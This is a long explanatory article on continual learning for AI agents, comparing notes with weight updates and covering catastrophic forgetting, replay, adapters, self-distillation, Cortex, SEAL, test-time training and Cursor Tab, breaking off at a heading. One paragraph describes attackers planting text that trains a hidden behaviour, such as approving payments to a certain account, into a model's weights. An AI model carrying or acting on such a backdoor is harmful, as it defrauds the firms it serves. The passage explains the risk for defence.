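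The main measure was an agent's best score so far, averaged over the 30 minutes and counted as zero until its first valid solution. On a scale of 0 to 100, experience raised this measure by about 21 points for both Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 gained only 3.0 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6.1 and Opus 5 gained 7.5. The smaller gains are uncertain. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its results varied by as much as 7.1 points, more than its average gain.

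Most of the advantage seems to come from a faster start. Kimi K3 produced its first valid solution 9.2 minutes sooner with experience. For a solution worth 80 points, that alone would add 80 × 9.2/30, or about 25 points, to the average. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the stateful agents led by 24 points on average, but by only 1.2 at the end. The final results of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than a point worse with experience.

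An agent that closed the April accounts in half the time would still be useful to a firm, even if the accounts were no more accurate. But that would be a different kind of improvement from the one in the banking study, where the agent succeeded at requests it had previously failed.

Qin and colleagues also gave agents insights from the relevant earlier problems, insights shuffled between problems, or no insights. The relevant insights changed how the agents started and what they tried, but didn't consistently improve the final result. Better retrieval alone would therefore probably not have closed the gap, since these agents already had the relevant insights.

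## Why do deployed models usually keep their weights fixed?

Training a model on its experience would save the agent from searching for notes and might teach it more. The mechanics are easy because, as Goedecke points out in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, a developer could keep running new conversations through the training process that produced the model. But Goedecke expects a model trained this way to get worse without close human supervision.

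### How new training damages old abilities

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen trained a small neural network to add. The network first learned 17 sums that involve a 1, such as 9 + 1, until it got them all right. It then trained on 17 sums that involve a 2. Its accuracy on the first set fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth.

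People also forget old material when they learn something similar, but more slowly. In an older experiment, volunteers who had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", gradually forgot those pairs as they learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

A model with only two weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose it predicts how many days a payment takes to arrive:

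y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The input x₁ is 1 for every payment, and x₂ is 1 only if the payment goes abroad. Task A is a domestic payment, with x = (1, 0), which takes one day. The weights w = (1, 0) get this right. Task B is a payment abroad, with x = (1, 1), which takes three days. The model predicts one day, so its error is 2. The smallest change to the weights that corrects it is

Δw = (error / ‖x‖²) x = (2/2)(1, 1) = (1, 1)

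which makes the weights (2, 1). The model now correctly predicts three days for a payment abroad, but it predicts two days for a domestic one. The weights (1, 2) would have fitted both tasks, with one day for any payment and two more for going abroad. Training on task B alone had no reason to prefer them, and (2, 1) was closer to where it started.

The damage happened because both tasks use w₁. If payments abroad had the input (0, 1), training on them would have changed only w₂, and the model's predictions for domestic payments would have stayed the same. But the model would have had to learn everything about payments abroad from scratch, including the one day that all payments take. French makes the same point about larger networks, whose shared weights let them generalise but also let new learning disrupt the old. Some early remedies reduced forgetting by making the sets of units used for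 different patterns overlap less, but the networks generalised less well.

A memory has to be plastic enough to take in new information and stable enough to keep what it already has. Researchers call balancing the two the stability-plasticity problem. Freezing the weights gives complete stability and no plasticity, so the agent can adapt only through its notes and context.

### Replaying old examples

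Suppose the developer keeps the domestic payment and alternates it with the payment abroad. Starting from (2, 1), correcting the domestic prediction changes the weights to (1, 1). Correcting the foreign prediction then gives (1.5, 1.5), and correcting the domestic one again gives (1, 1.5). Each further round halves the remaining error, so the weights approach (1, 2), which fits both payments.

This method is called replay. For a language model, the developer mixes old training text with the new, or adds a penalty for changing the model's answers on old text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the combined objective as

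total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on the replayed text

where a larger λ puts more weight on keeping old abilities. Developers often can't get a model's original training text, but Marek and colleagues found that the model can generate a substitute. They trained a 2-million-parameter model on four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. With ordinary training, each new task wiped out the earlier ones. When the model also practised on examples that it had generated before each new task, it kept them all.

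They also trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Penalising changes in its predictions on replayed text almost eliminated the drop in its scores on tests of science and general knowledge. However, ordinary training on general text from another source caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model had to learn that text as well. *MSSR* (2026), a paper on choosing what to replay, considers replay more practical for large models than most alternatives because it changes only the training data.

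Replay can't help a model that has no room left. In the payments example, suppose a third task has x = (0, 1) and y = 5. This task requires w₂ = 5, but the first two together require w₂ = 2, so no pair of weights fits all three. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would be 1.5 to 3 megabytes for a model with 6 million parameters. When they trained a model of this size on 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a version trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve without that loss. Companies train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. The models that a firm could most easily afford to retrain may therefore have the least room for the firm's rules.

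### How much do current models forget?

Han, Song and Park (2026) found in *A Deafening Silence* that forgetting still occurs in much larger networks, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. By freezing different parts of several smaller models, they traced most of it to the output embeddings, the weights that score each token as a candidate for the next one. The damage was worst for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text, probably because training raises the scores of tokens that do appear at the expense of the others. An accounts model trained for a month on courier bills could therefore get worse at writing about dividends. Editing the affected weights afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss, so it is much better to prevent this damage than to repair it.

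In ordinary commercial training, forgetting seems to be milder. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions on 12 public tests. They counted each question that a model got right before the extra training and wrong afterwards, because averages can hide losses. For example, a model might lose 10 correct answers and gain 10 others, so that it scores 70 out of 100 both times, but the new answers don't make up for the lost ones. They also corrected for lucky guesses. With four choices per question, their formula attributes (0.30/3) × 0.30 of all answers to guessing, or 3 of the 10 losses in this example.

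In one study, most training caused low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Bigger models usually forgot less, although an earlier study it cites found the opposite. Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in how models answered. For example, a coding model asked about a US president might reply and then add code, which made its answer hard to score.

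These results suggest that catastrophic forgetting alone does not explain why companies freeze their models. Specialist teams already train a great deal of new material into a model's weights between releases without ruining it. But they choose the training data, test the result and can discard a bad version. An agent that learned from its daily work would need some substitute for these safeguards.

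### Deciding what to train on

Everyday work rarely comes with correct answers to train on. Suppose the accounts agent files 400 bills in a month and gets 90% right. The finance manager notices and corrects 3 of the 40 mistakes. If the training process treats every uncorrected bill as a good example, 37 of its 397 examples are wrong, and the model learns to repeat those mistakes. Training only on the 3 corrections would avoid this, but that is very little data, and it covers only mistakes that the manager finds easy to spot.

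Even a clear success doesn't show which steps to repeat. Suppose an agent closes a firm's monthly accounts, and its ledger matches the bank balance after 300 steps. It may still have filed a courier bill under the wrong heading, because the total is the same either way. Reinforcement learning with one reward for the whole job would make that mistake more likely along with the good steps. Over thousands of attempts, the bad steps would tend to stand out because they would also appear in failures, but a firm closes its monthly accounts only twelve times a year.

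Goedecke adds that training involves luck. The same method and data can produce models with different abilities if the random starting point changes, so an update may turn out badly even when the lessons in it are sound. A person who notices this can restore the previous version, but an automatic process would need a test to detect the problem, and the uncorrected bills can't be used as one.

### One model for many customers

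A company that sells access to a model also has to decide which customers' work to train it on. If one accounting firm's work trains the weights that every customer uses, the model may reveal the terms of Harlow's contract to a competitor. A scaffold can restrict who can open a file, but weights have no such permissions. Customers' rules can also conflict, as in the earlier example of the courier bills.

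Some customers may try to do harm. Goedecke worries that attackers could plant text that trains a hidden behaviour into the model, such as approving payments to a certain account. An instruction hidden in a document normally affects only an agent that reads it. If the instruction gets into the weights, it could take effect months later in a job that never involves the document. Poisoned notes are dangerous too, but the company can delete them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, nobody yet knows how to remove a harmful pattern from the weights reliably. Each update also produces an untested model, so the company would have to repeat at least some of its safety tests.

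Giving each customer separate weights would keep their experience apart, but it would add storage and running costs. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so copies for 1,000 firms would need 140 TB. Running them would cost more than storing them. A provider can process many customers' requests together when they share the same weights, but a separate copy occupies expensive chips even if its owner sends only a few requests an hour. Small add-on sets of weights reduce this cost a lot. *Transformer* compares the size of one to a short phone video.

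Separate weights also make upgrades harder. A firm that had trained its own model for six months could reasonably decide to keep it, because a new model wouldn't have what the old one learned. That would leave the provider supporting many outdated versions.

### Learning in text instead

Letta argues that agents can avoid many of these problems by learning in text. Text also makes better use of feedback. A sentence from the manager about Harlow's fixed fee identifies both the mistake and the reason for it, while reinforcement learning often reduces a whole attempt to one number. Lessons are also easier to undo in text, because the firm can keep every version of its notes but couldn't practically keep a full copy of a large model for every small lesson.

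The banking study supports part of this, since notes based on full corrections helped more than notes based only on success or failure. But the researchers never trained a model on the same corrections, so they didn't show that storing them as text works better than training on them. Models also don't always write useful notes. Goedecke quotes a paper in which skill files written by models gave no benefit on average, but argues that models can write useful ones after the task.

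The main argument against keeping weights fixed is that some knowledge can't be put into words. In *Why We Need Continual Learning*, Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) say, for example, that no prompt, however long, could convey the texture that distinguishes a tumour from a harmless mark on a scan, or the small variations that make a speaker's rhythm recognisable.

They work for a16z, a venture capital firm, and offer no experiments to support this claim, which also seems too strong. A scaffold could save the scans themselves and show several to a model that reads images, so the limits of language don't apply to everything outside the weights. Training on thousands of scans may well work better than looking at twenty, but this would need to be tested. An experienced bookkeeper's sense that an invoice looks forged could also be hard to put into words, but the manager can say most of what she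 tells the accounts agent in a sentence.

Another argument is that text is a poor way to hold many facts that depend on each other. How to treat one bill might depend on a contract, a tax rule, a date and two exceptions, and a search could easily miss one of them. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports some evidence from Synapse, a Georgia Institute of Technology method for training models on new events. The researchers invented 41 scenarios set between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon in Japan, so that no model could already know the answers. Another model turned the facts into articles, questions, and right and wrong answers, which the researchers used for training. Gemma 3 then answered 79.1% of questions correctly, compared with 53.7% using one alternative method, and Llama 3.1 scored 73.7% compared with 63.3%. The advantage was greatest on questions that connected several events.

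Searching a database still worked better for exact numbers, such as the wind speed in a storm. Inc. Russia doesn't name the methods behind the two lower scores, so we can't tell from those scores whether trained weights beat a good search on connected facts. The researchers also knew every right answer in advance, and the accounts firm wouldn't.

In programming, by contrast, Goedecke says that training a model on a company's code has mostly failed to teach it how the code works, though many people expected in 2023 that it would. The training material may explain the difference. Synapse practised using the facts in many forms, while training directly on code may mostly teach a model to reproduce it. The cartridges described earlier relied on practice conversations for the same reason. Even varied material may not prevent a problem that Aubakirova and Bornstein warn about, in which a model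 learns a new fact but doesn't update what follows from it. For example, it could learn that Harlow's contract has ended and still apply the fixed fee.

### Who runs the learning

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that the underlying problem is that models depend on human engineers to manage their learning. The engineers collect the data, choose the order of training, define the rewards and check the results, and then the learning stops. A child does much of this alone, by deciding what to watch, what to try and when to ask for help. The paper's claim that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" is fair as a description of the weights, but too strong for agents that keep notes, given the gains described in the last section.

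The proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observing, as babies do when they pick up the sounds of their native language. System B learns by acting, as toddlers do when they learn to walk. A's predictions reduce the number of things B has to try, and B's actions gather better data for A. System M does the engineers' job of deciding what to learn from, which system should learn and when to replay old experiences, based on signals such as surprise and uncertainty. In the accounts agent, System M might detect that the manager had contradicted a confident decision, save the episode, and replay it that night with older bills.

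System M follows fixed rules during an agent's life, so something has to produce good rules beforehand. Dupoux and colleagues suggest a process like evolution. If φ stands for an agent's inherited settings, they want the φ that minimises

L(A₀, B₀, A₁, B₁, …, A_K, B_K)

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two learning systems after i updates, and L is a score for the agent's whole simulated life, with lower values being better. People would design only the scoring rule and the simulated environments.

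One life gives only one score, so the process could need millions of lives, each with millions of observations, or at least a trillion observations in total. It also wouldn't solve the problem of finding a learning signal. The scoring rule would have to reward useful learning, and a System M that developed in simulations would have to recognise what is worth learning in a real office. Dupoux and colleagues report no experiments with the full design. They call it a tentative blueprint and think fully autonomous learning across many kinds of task is probably decades away.

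## Which methods write experience into weights, and how well do they work?

Most tested methods are less ambitious than System M. They require good training material chosen in advance, and focus on writing it into the weights without damaging the model's existing knowledge. Some limit which weights can change, and others change what the model is trained to imitate. A few let the model write its own training material or update itself as it reads. Several greatly reduce forgetting, but the best evidence comes from fairly small models and mostly concerns facts.

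### LoRA adapters

The small add-on sets of weights mentioned in the last section usually come from LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the model and trains an add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the model's grids of weights, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where A turns the layer's input into a short list of r numbers, and B turns that list into a change in the layer's output. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With r = 32, A and B have 262,144 weights between them, which is 1.6% as many.

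The firm could keep its bookkeeping rules in its own adapter and get the original model back by removing the adapter. But if the adapter contained 30 rules, the firm couldn't remove just the courier rule.

The model's behaviour can still change when W is frozen. For an input x, the adapter changes the output by B(Ax), which is zero only if Ax is zero or B maps it to zero. An adapter trained on courier bills can therefore also change how the agent files taxi fares and postage.

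Training a separate adapter for every document takes time, and some systems avoid it. The survey *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes Doc2LoRA, in which a second network reads a document and produces an adapter in one pass. Developers have to train the second network first, but each new adapter is then quick to produce.

### Updating only the relevant memory slots

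*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which LoRA forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning but also learned less. The paper's own method changes far fewer weights at a time. It needs a model with a memory layer, a large table of slots that replaces one of the usual layers. Each slot has a key and a value, which work much as they do in attention but are trained weights. Each token uses only the slots that match it best.

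Training every slot that a courier bill activates would still cause forgetting, because some of those slots do general work such as handling grammar. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses often and other text uses rarely. The score for slot i is

score(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] × log[(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

where c(i) is how often the new text uses the slot, N is the number of samples of ordinary text, and nᵢ is the number of those samples that use the slot. Suppose N is 1,000. A slot that gets 2% of the lookups on courier bills but also appears in 999 of the samples scores about 0.00002. One that gets only 0.5% of the lookups but appears in just 9 samples scores 0.023, more than a thousand times higher. The method trains the values in the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

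In the main test, Lin and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a million slots 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, using several paraphrases of each. The model's score on a different set of questions fell by 89% when they trained all the weights, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory finetuning, which learned the new facts at least as well.

The percentages exaggerate the damage because the starting score seems to have been only about 0.14 out of 1, judging by training runs so gentle that they barely changed the model. The methods also used different optimizers, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes. When they all used the same one, sparse finetuning still caused less forgetting, but by a smaller margin. With the optimizer that suited sparse finetuning, LoRA caused less forgetting than before but also less learning, scoring at most 0.58 on the new facts,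 compared with over 0.7 for the sparse method. So the advantage seems real, but choosing the right slots doesn't explain the whole gap between 71% and 11%.

Each fact typically involved 100 to 500 slots, although updating 25 was enough for the model to answer some questions. At 500 slots per fact, 1,000 facts require up to 500,000 slot updates in a table of a million slots. Many more facts would probably start to overwrite each other, though related facts might share slots.

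Most existing models have no memory layers, so *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to models that have finished their main training. It reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. Training all the weights instead taught the model little and made it much worse at school mathematics problems. But both papers test whether models learn facts, which an agent can already look up in a database. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, and hope similar updates could eventually make agents better at skills such as coding.

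### Teaching a model with its own better-informed answers

A model that files a courier bill wrongly will often file it correctly when the manager's explanation is in its context. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference for training. One copy of the model, the student, answers a question without help. Another copy, the teacher, gets the same question with a worked example. At each step of the student's answer, the teacher assigns its own probability to each possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

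If x is the question, c is the worked example, y is an answer and θ is the student's weights, the training minimises

L(θ) = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) ) = E[ log( π_θ(y | x) / π(y | x, c) ) ]

Here π_θ gives the student's probabilities and π gives the teacher's. E is the average over answers the student writes. KL is the same measure used to train cartridges, but here training changes the model's weights instead of a cache.

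Suppose the student is about to name the account for a courier bill. It gives "overheads" a probability of 90% and "direct costs" 10%, while the teacher, having read the manager's explanation, gives 5% and 95%. The loss at this token is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95) ≈ 2.38

If training moves the student to 10% and 90%, the loss drops to about 0.02. Where the student and teacher already agree, such as on the date of the bill, the loss is zero and doesn't push the model to change. Ordinary fine-tuning would also train the model to copy the example's exact wording, which is unrelated to couriers.

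Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by swapping the two distributions in the KL term. They also made the teacher a slow-moving average of recent versions of the student. A fixed teacher couldn't benefit from what the student had learned, and using the latest student as the teacher made training unstable.

Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, was trained separately on three skills. The old-ability scores below are averages over six general tests, on which the model averaged 65.5% before this training.

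| New skill | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Old abilities, ordinary | Old abilities, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Choosing software tools | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

In all three cases, the model learned more with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot much less. It still lost some abilities in ways the averages don't show. After the science training, its score on following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8% with self-distillation and to 35.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. When one model learned the three skills in turn, it largely kept the earlier ones with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each skill as soon as it began training on the next.

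Self-distillation also worked for new facts. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which it couldn't have seen in its original training. The model then got every detail right on 89% of direct questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning and 91% for a model that wasn't trained on the articles but was always given the correct one. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, self-distillation scored 98% and ordinary fine-tuning 80%. This is encouraging because models often learn a new fact without learning what follows from it.

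However, the teacher had both the article and the correct answer. When it had only the article, the score on direct questions fell from 89% to 75%. The accounts agent would have a correct answer for the few bills the manager corrected, but not for the mistakes she missed. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from unreliable examples and ordinary conversations to future work.

How well self-distillation works also depends on how well the model learns in context. On the science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by 4 points with 7 billion parameters and by 7 points with 14 billion. Leading models might therefore benefit more. It used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also sometimes taught the student to begin answers with "Based on the text...", even though the student had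 no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

### Cortex

*Cortex* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at ByteDance and two Chinese universities, combines self-distillation with limits on which weights can change. The method starts with a context that already helps the model, such as the instructions for unfamiliar software. The model writes questions that the context would help answer, then answers them using the context. A copy of the model without the context learns to give the same answers. For the courier rule, the practice questions might include a motorbike delivery, a refund from a courier and a taxi fare that the firm charges to a client.

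Leaving out a scaling factor, the loss is

β KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) + α × mean[(h_student − h_teacher)²]

The first part compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token. The second compares their internal activations, h, so the student learns to match how the teacher processes the question as well as how it answers. The second part helped preserve old abilities but slightly reduced how much the model learned.

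Cortex changes only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. One version adds LoRA-style changes to the existing weights. The other keeps those weights fixed and widens the layers slightly by adding new units. Changing only these layers led to better learning and retention than changing the attention layers as well.

Zhang and colleagues measure learning by how much of the context's benefit remains after they remove the context:

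consolidation rate = (score after training − original score) / (score with context − original score)

Suppose the accounts agent files 20% of unusual bills correctly without its notes and 90% with them. With a consolidation rate of 88.9%, it would file about 82% correctly without notes after training. The retention rate is the agent's score on unrelated questions after training, divided by its score before training.

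A 14-billion-parameter model learned 50 factual edits one after another. The version with added units had a consolidation rate of 88.9% and a retention rate of 99.8%, compared with 22.7% and 96.0% for AlphaEdit, an older method for editing facts in a model's weights. Cortex could not go back to earlier contexts, but it could keep the practice questions it had generated from them and have the latest model answer them again.

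Those old questions could cause trouble when a rule changes. If the firm stops charging clients for couriers in June, the model before its June update would still give the old answer to a replayed March question about couriers. The developer would have to remove such questions or write new answers for them.

The tests also covered agent experience, unfamiliar programming interfaces, personality changes and suppressing existing knowledge. They included models with up to 120 billion parameters, so the evidence isn't limited to small models. In most settings, none of the other methods tested beat Cortex on both learning and retention. But Zhang and colleagues built the contexts by hand for each model and task, choosing ones that produced a large improvement. For agents playing a household game or handling customer requests, the training tasks came from the test environment, and Cortex kept only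 the successful attempts. Cortex therefore still needed either a person to supply a useful lesson or a reliable way to recognise success.

### Letting the model write its own lessons

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes SEAL, a method that trains a model to write better training material for itself. Each piece of this material, called a self-edit, can be a list of facts that follow from a passage or a choice of training settings.

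SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads some new information C, writes a self-edit SE and trains on it:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, θ is the original weights and θ′ is the updated weights. The updated model then answers questions without seeing C. The outer loop rewards self-edits that lead to better answers and trains the original model to write more like them. During this stage, the trial updates only serve to judge the self-edits. Once the model has learned to write good self-edits, an update made with them can stay in its weights.

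Zweiger and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with short passages and questions about them. The table shows the share of questions the model answered correctly without the passage, after learning either one passage or 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
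| The passage and material written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, as with the raw company code in the last section. The outer loop, which teaches the model to write good self-edits, added 7.3 points when the model had one passage to absorb but only 2.8 when it had 200. The passages were simple enough for the original model to understand in context, so a score below 50% means that storing them in the weights was still a poor substitute for having the text in context.

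The outer loop takes a lot of compute because judging each self-edit requires separate training runs. In each of two rounds, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages, and the researchers tried each self-edit three times. Each round took 750 small training runs, or about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips.

SEAL also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. Its scores on them declined, though they didn't collapse. The reward counted only questions about the current passage, so the outer loop didn't penalize self-edits that damaged older knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues suggest adding such a penalty. SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which the accounts firm would have to write or generate.

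In a second test, a one-billion-parameter model chose settings for training on visual puzzles. Its choices led to a correct solution in 29 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 before it had learned to choose. But the test used only eight puzzles, selected because the model could solve them with good settings, and it solved all eight when people chose the settings.

A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit broadly enough to include changes to an agent's scaffold, but in practice it still lets the model choose only training data and settings.

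### Updating the weights while reading

Test-time training changes a model's weights while someone is using it. In the version by Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the model reads about 1,000 tokens, measures how well it predicted them and adjusts some of its weights before reading on. If Wᵢ is the weights after batch i, b is the number of tokens in a batch, η is the step size and ℓₜ is the error in predicting token t, then

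Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − (η/b) Σₜ ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁)

where the sum covers the tokens in that batch and ∇ gives the direction that increases the error fastest. Reading 128,000 tokens takes about 128 such updates. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so anything earlier has to survive in the weights.

Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to learn this way, so Tandon and colleagues add an outer loop that searches for good starting weights. During training, the model reads each text as it would in use, updating its weights as it reads. The outer loop then adjusts the starting weights to improve the model's predictions over the whole text. To limit forgetting, Tandon and colleagues let the model update only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network as it reads, and they place a fixed layer beside each one to preserve older knowledge.

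A 3-billion-parameter model with test-time training predicted text slightly better than one with full attention, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. But it was very bad at finding exact details. In a test with a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, the model with full attention found the passkey 99% of the time, and the one with test-time training found it 6% of the time.

That 6% is about what we would expect if the model could find the passkey only in the last 8,000 tokens, one-sixteenth of the text. The same pattern holds at shorter lengths, with success rates of 13% at 64,000 tokens and 24% at 32,000. The weight updates therefore seem to have preserved almost none of these exact details. They can still improve predictions because most words depend more on a text's subject and style than on any one string. An accounts agent using this method might learn how the firm describes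 its bills but forget the Harlow exception.

These updates normally don't outlast the text that produced them. Tandon and colleagues' training method resets the updated layers between documents, and Zweiger and colleagues describe test-time training as a temporary change to the weights. Unless a developer saved the updated layers, the April session would start with the original weights, so the method would belong with working memory even though it changes weights. Even with saved layers, years of updates might not work, because the outer loop trains the model to learn from one text at a time.

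In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) propose a model whose parts learn at different speeds. In a standard language model, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. Their design adds parts that update at speeds between these extremes. One part might update every few thousand tokens and another every million. The fast parts adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while the slower parts keep it longer. If new bills overwrote the courier rule in a fast part, a slower one could help restore it.

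Hope, a model component built on this principle, has promising reported results on learning new languages, answering questions about new documents and reading long texts. Its slower parts could carry a lesson into later sessions, but only if the developer saved and reloaded those parts' weights.

### How far the tests go

The methods with the clearest measurements have had quite different tests:

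| Method | Main model size | What it learned | Longest series | Outlasts the session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory finetuning | 1.3 billion | Facts | 1,824 passages | Yes |
| Self-distillation | 7 billion | Skills and facts | 3 skills | Yes |
| Cortex | 14 billion, with others up to 120 billion | Facts, skills and behaviour | 50 facts in the headline test | Yes |
| SEAL | 1 and 7 billion | Facts and training settings | A short series of passages | Yes, if the update is kept |
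| End-to-end test-time training | 3 billion | The text it was reading | 128,000 tokens | Normally no |

The longest series of updates in which earlier changes had to survive later ones involved facts. A firm already has a good way to store facts, so the three skills in the self-distillation test are more relevant to whether weights can do something that notes can't. But three is a very short series. An agent that learned one new procedure a week would go through 52 in a year, and if each update erased 0.5% of its remaining old ability, it would lose about 23% over the year.

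Doubts about whether these methods work on larger models apply to only some of them. Cortex worked on some much larger models, and self-distillation worked better as model size increased within the range tested. There is less evidence for sparse memory finetuning and end-to-end test-time training at larger sizes. Methods that need a special architecture are also harder to try on a finished commercial model.

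### Fast notes and slow weights

The designs that seem most practical for agents store new information quickly as text and later move only some of it into the weights. They draw on complementary learning systems, a theory of human memory in which the hippocampus records new experiences quickly and the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns general patterns slowly. The hippocampus replays recent experiences, often during sleep, and the neocortex learns from them alongside older ones, much as a model trained with replay does.

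The ICML 2026 position paper on modular memory by Dorovatas and colleagues applies this parallel to agents, with the long-term store acting as the hippocampus and the model's weights as the neocortex. Cortex takes its name and much of its design from the same theory, though Zhang and colleagues say the biology is an inspiration, not a claim that the mechanisms are equivalent. Nested Learning also draws on the brain, but it focuses on what happens as new information arrives and leaves out later replay.

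The accounts agent would first store the manager's correction as a note. If the courier rule kept working for several months, the firm could include it in a training run, along with examples of older work. Testers would have time to compare the new model with the old one before the agent used it. The Harlow exception should probably remain a note, because it applies to one client and could change with the next contract.

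This arrangement makes most changes easy to reverse, but a rule trained into the weights can still conflict with a newer note. If the firm changes its courier policy after the training run, the agent has to follow the new note despite having practised the old policy hundreds of times. A cautious firm would therefore train on its most stable rules and keep checking that a note can override them.

The firm also has to decide whether training is worth the trouble. If the agent reads a 50-token note for each of 10,000 bills, it uses 500,000 tokens, which would cost $4 at the GPT-6.2 Astra price given earlier. Training the model just to save $4 would make no sense, so for a short rule the firm would need to show that training makes the agent better at new cases, such as the taxi fare, than the note does. Training could save more if it replaced a 100,000-token manual, which would use a billion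 tokens over the same bills and cost $8,000 at the full price or about $400 from the cache.

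## Which deployed systems already learn from use?

A few companies train deployed models on what happens when people use them. The best-documented case is Cursor, an AI code editor. People use "continual learning" for three different practices, and one of the other two would help the accounts firm more than Cursor's would.

Suppose a finance manager corrects a model's mistake on a courier bill in March. The company that made the model might add the conversation to the training data for its next model, which it releases in September. The model the manager is using never changes, so this is ordinary model development with a new source of data.

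Another company might run one shared model for all its customers and update it every few hours from their reactions. The manager's correction could then affect the model by evening, but so could conflicting corrections from other firms.

In the third practice, the correction changes only the agent that made the mistake. Agents that save notes already work this way, but very few systems do so by updating their weights. Letta similarly distinguishes learning at the "population level" from an individual agent learning from its own experience. It called Cursor's code-completion model the one notable exception to deployed language models having frozen weights, but that model learns at the population level.

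### Cursor Tab

Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and shows its prediction in the editor, where the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) say in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a lot of data on what programmers accept.

Cursor trains Tab on this data by reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

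0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so a suggestion is worth showing only when p is above 25%. This is the same kind of calculation as the one for using a note about Harlow, where the threshold was 92% because a mistake cost so much more. The real reward also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

To improve the model, Cursor estimates how the average reward J would change with the weights θ:

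∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a) ]

Here s is the state of the code, a is the model's action, π is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward. Accepting a suggestion makes similar ones more likely, and rejecting it makes them less likely. Suggestions that programmers accept 20% of the time receive an average reward of −0.05, so the model learns to make them less often.

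The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model that Cursor is training, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. This took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from withholding suggestions that programmers didn't want.

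### Composer

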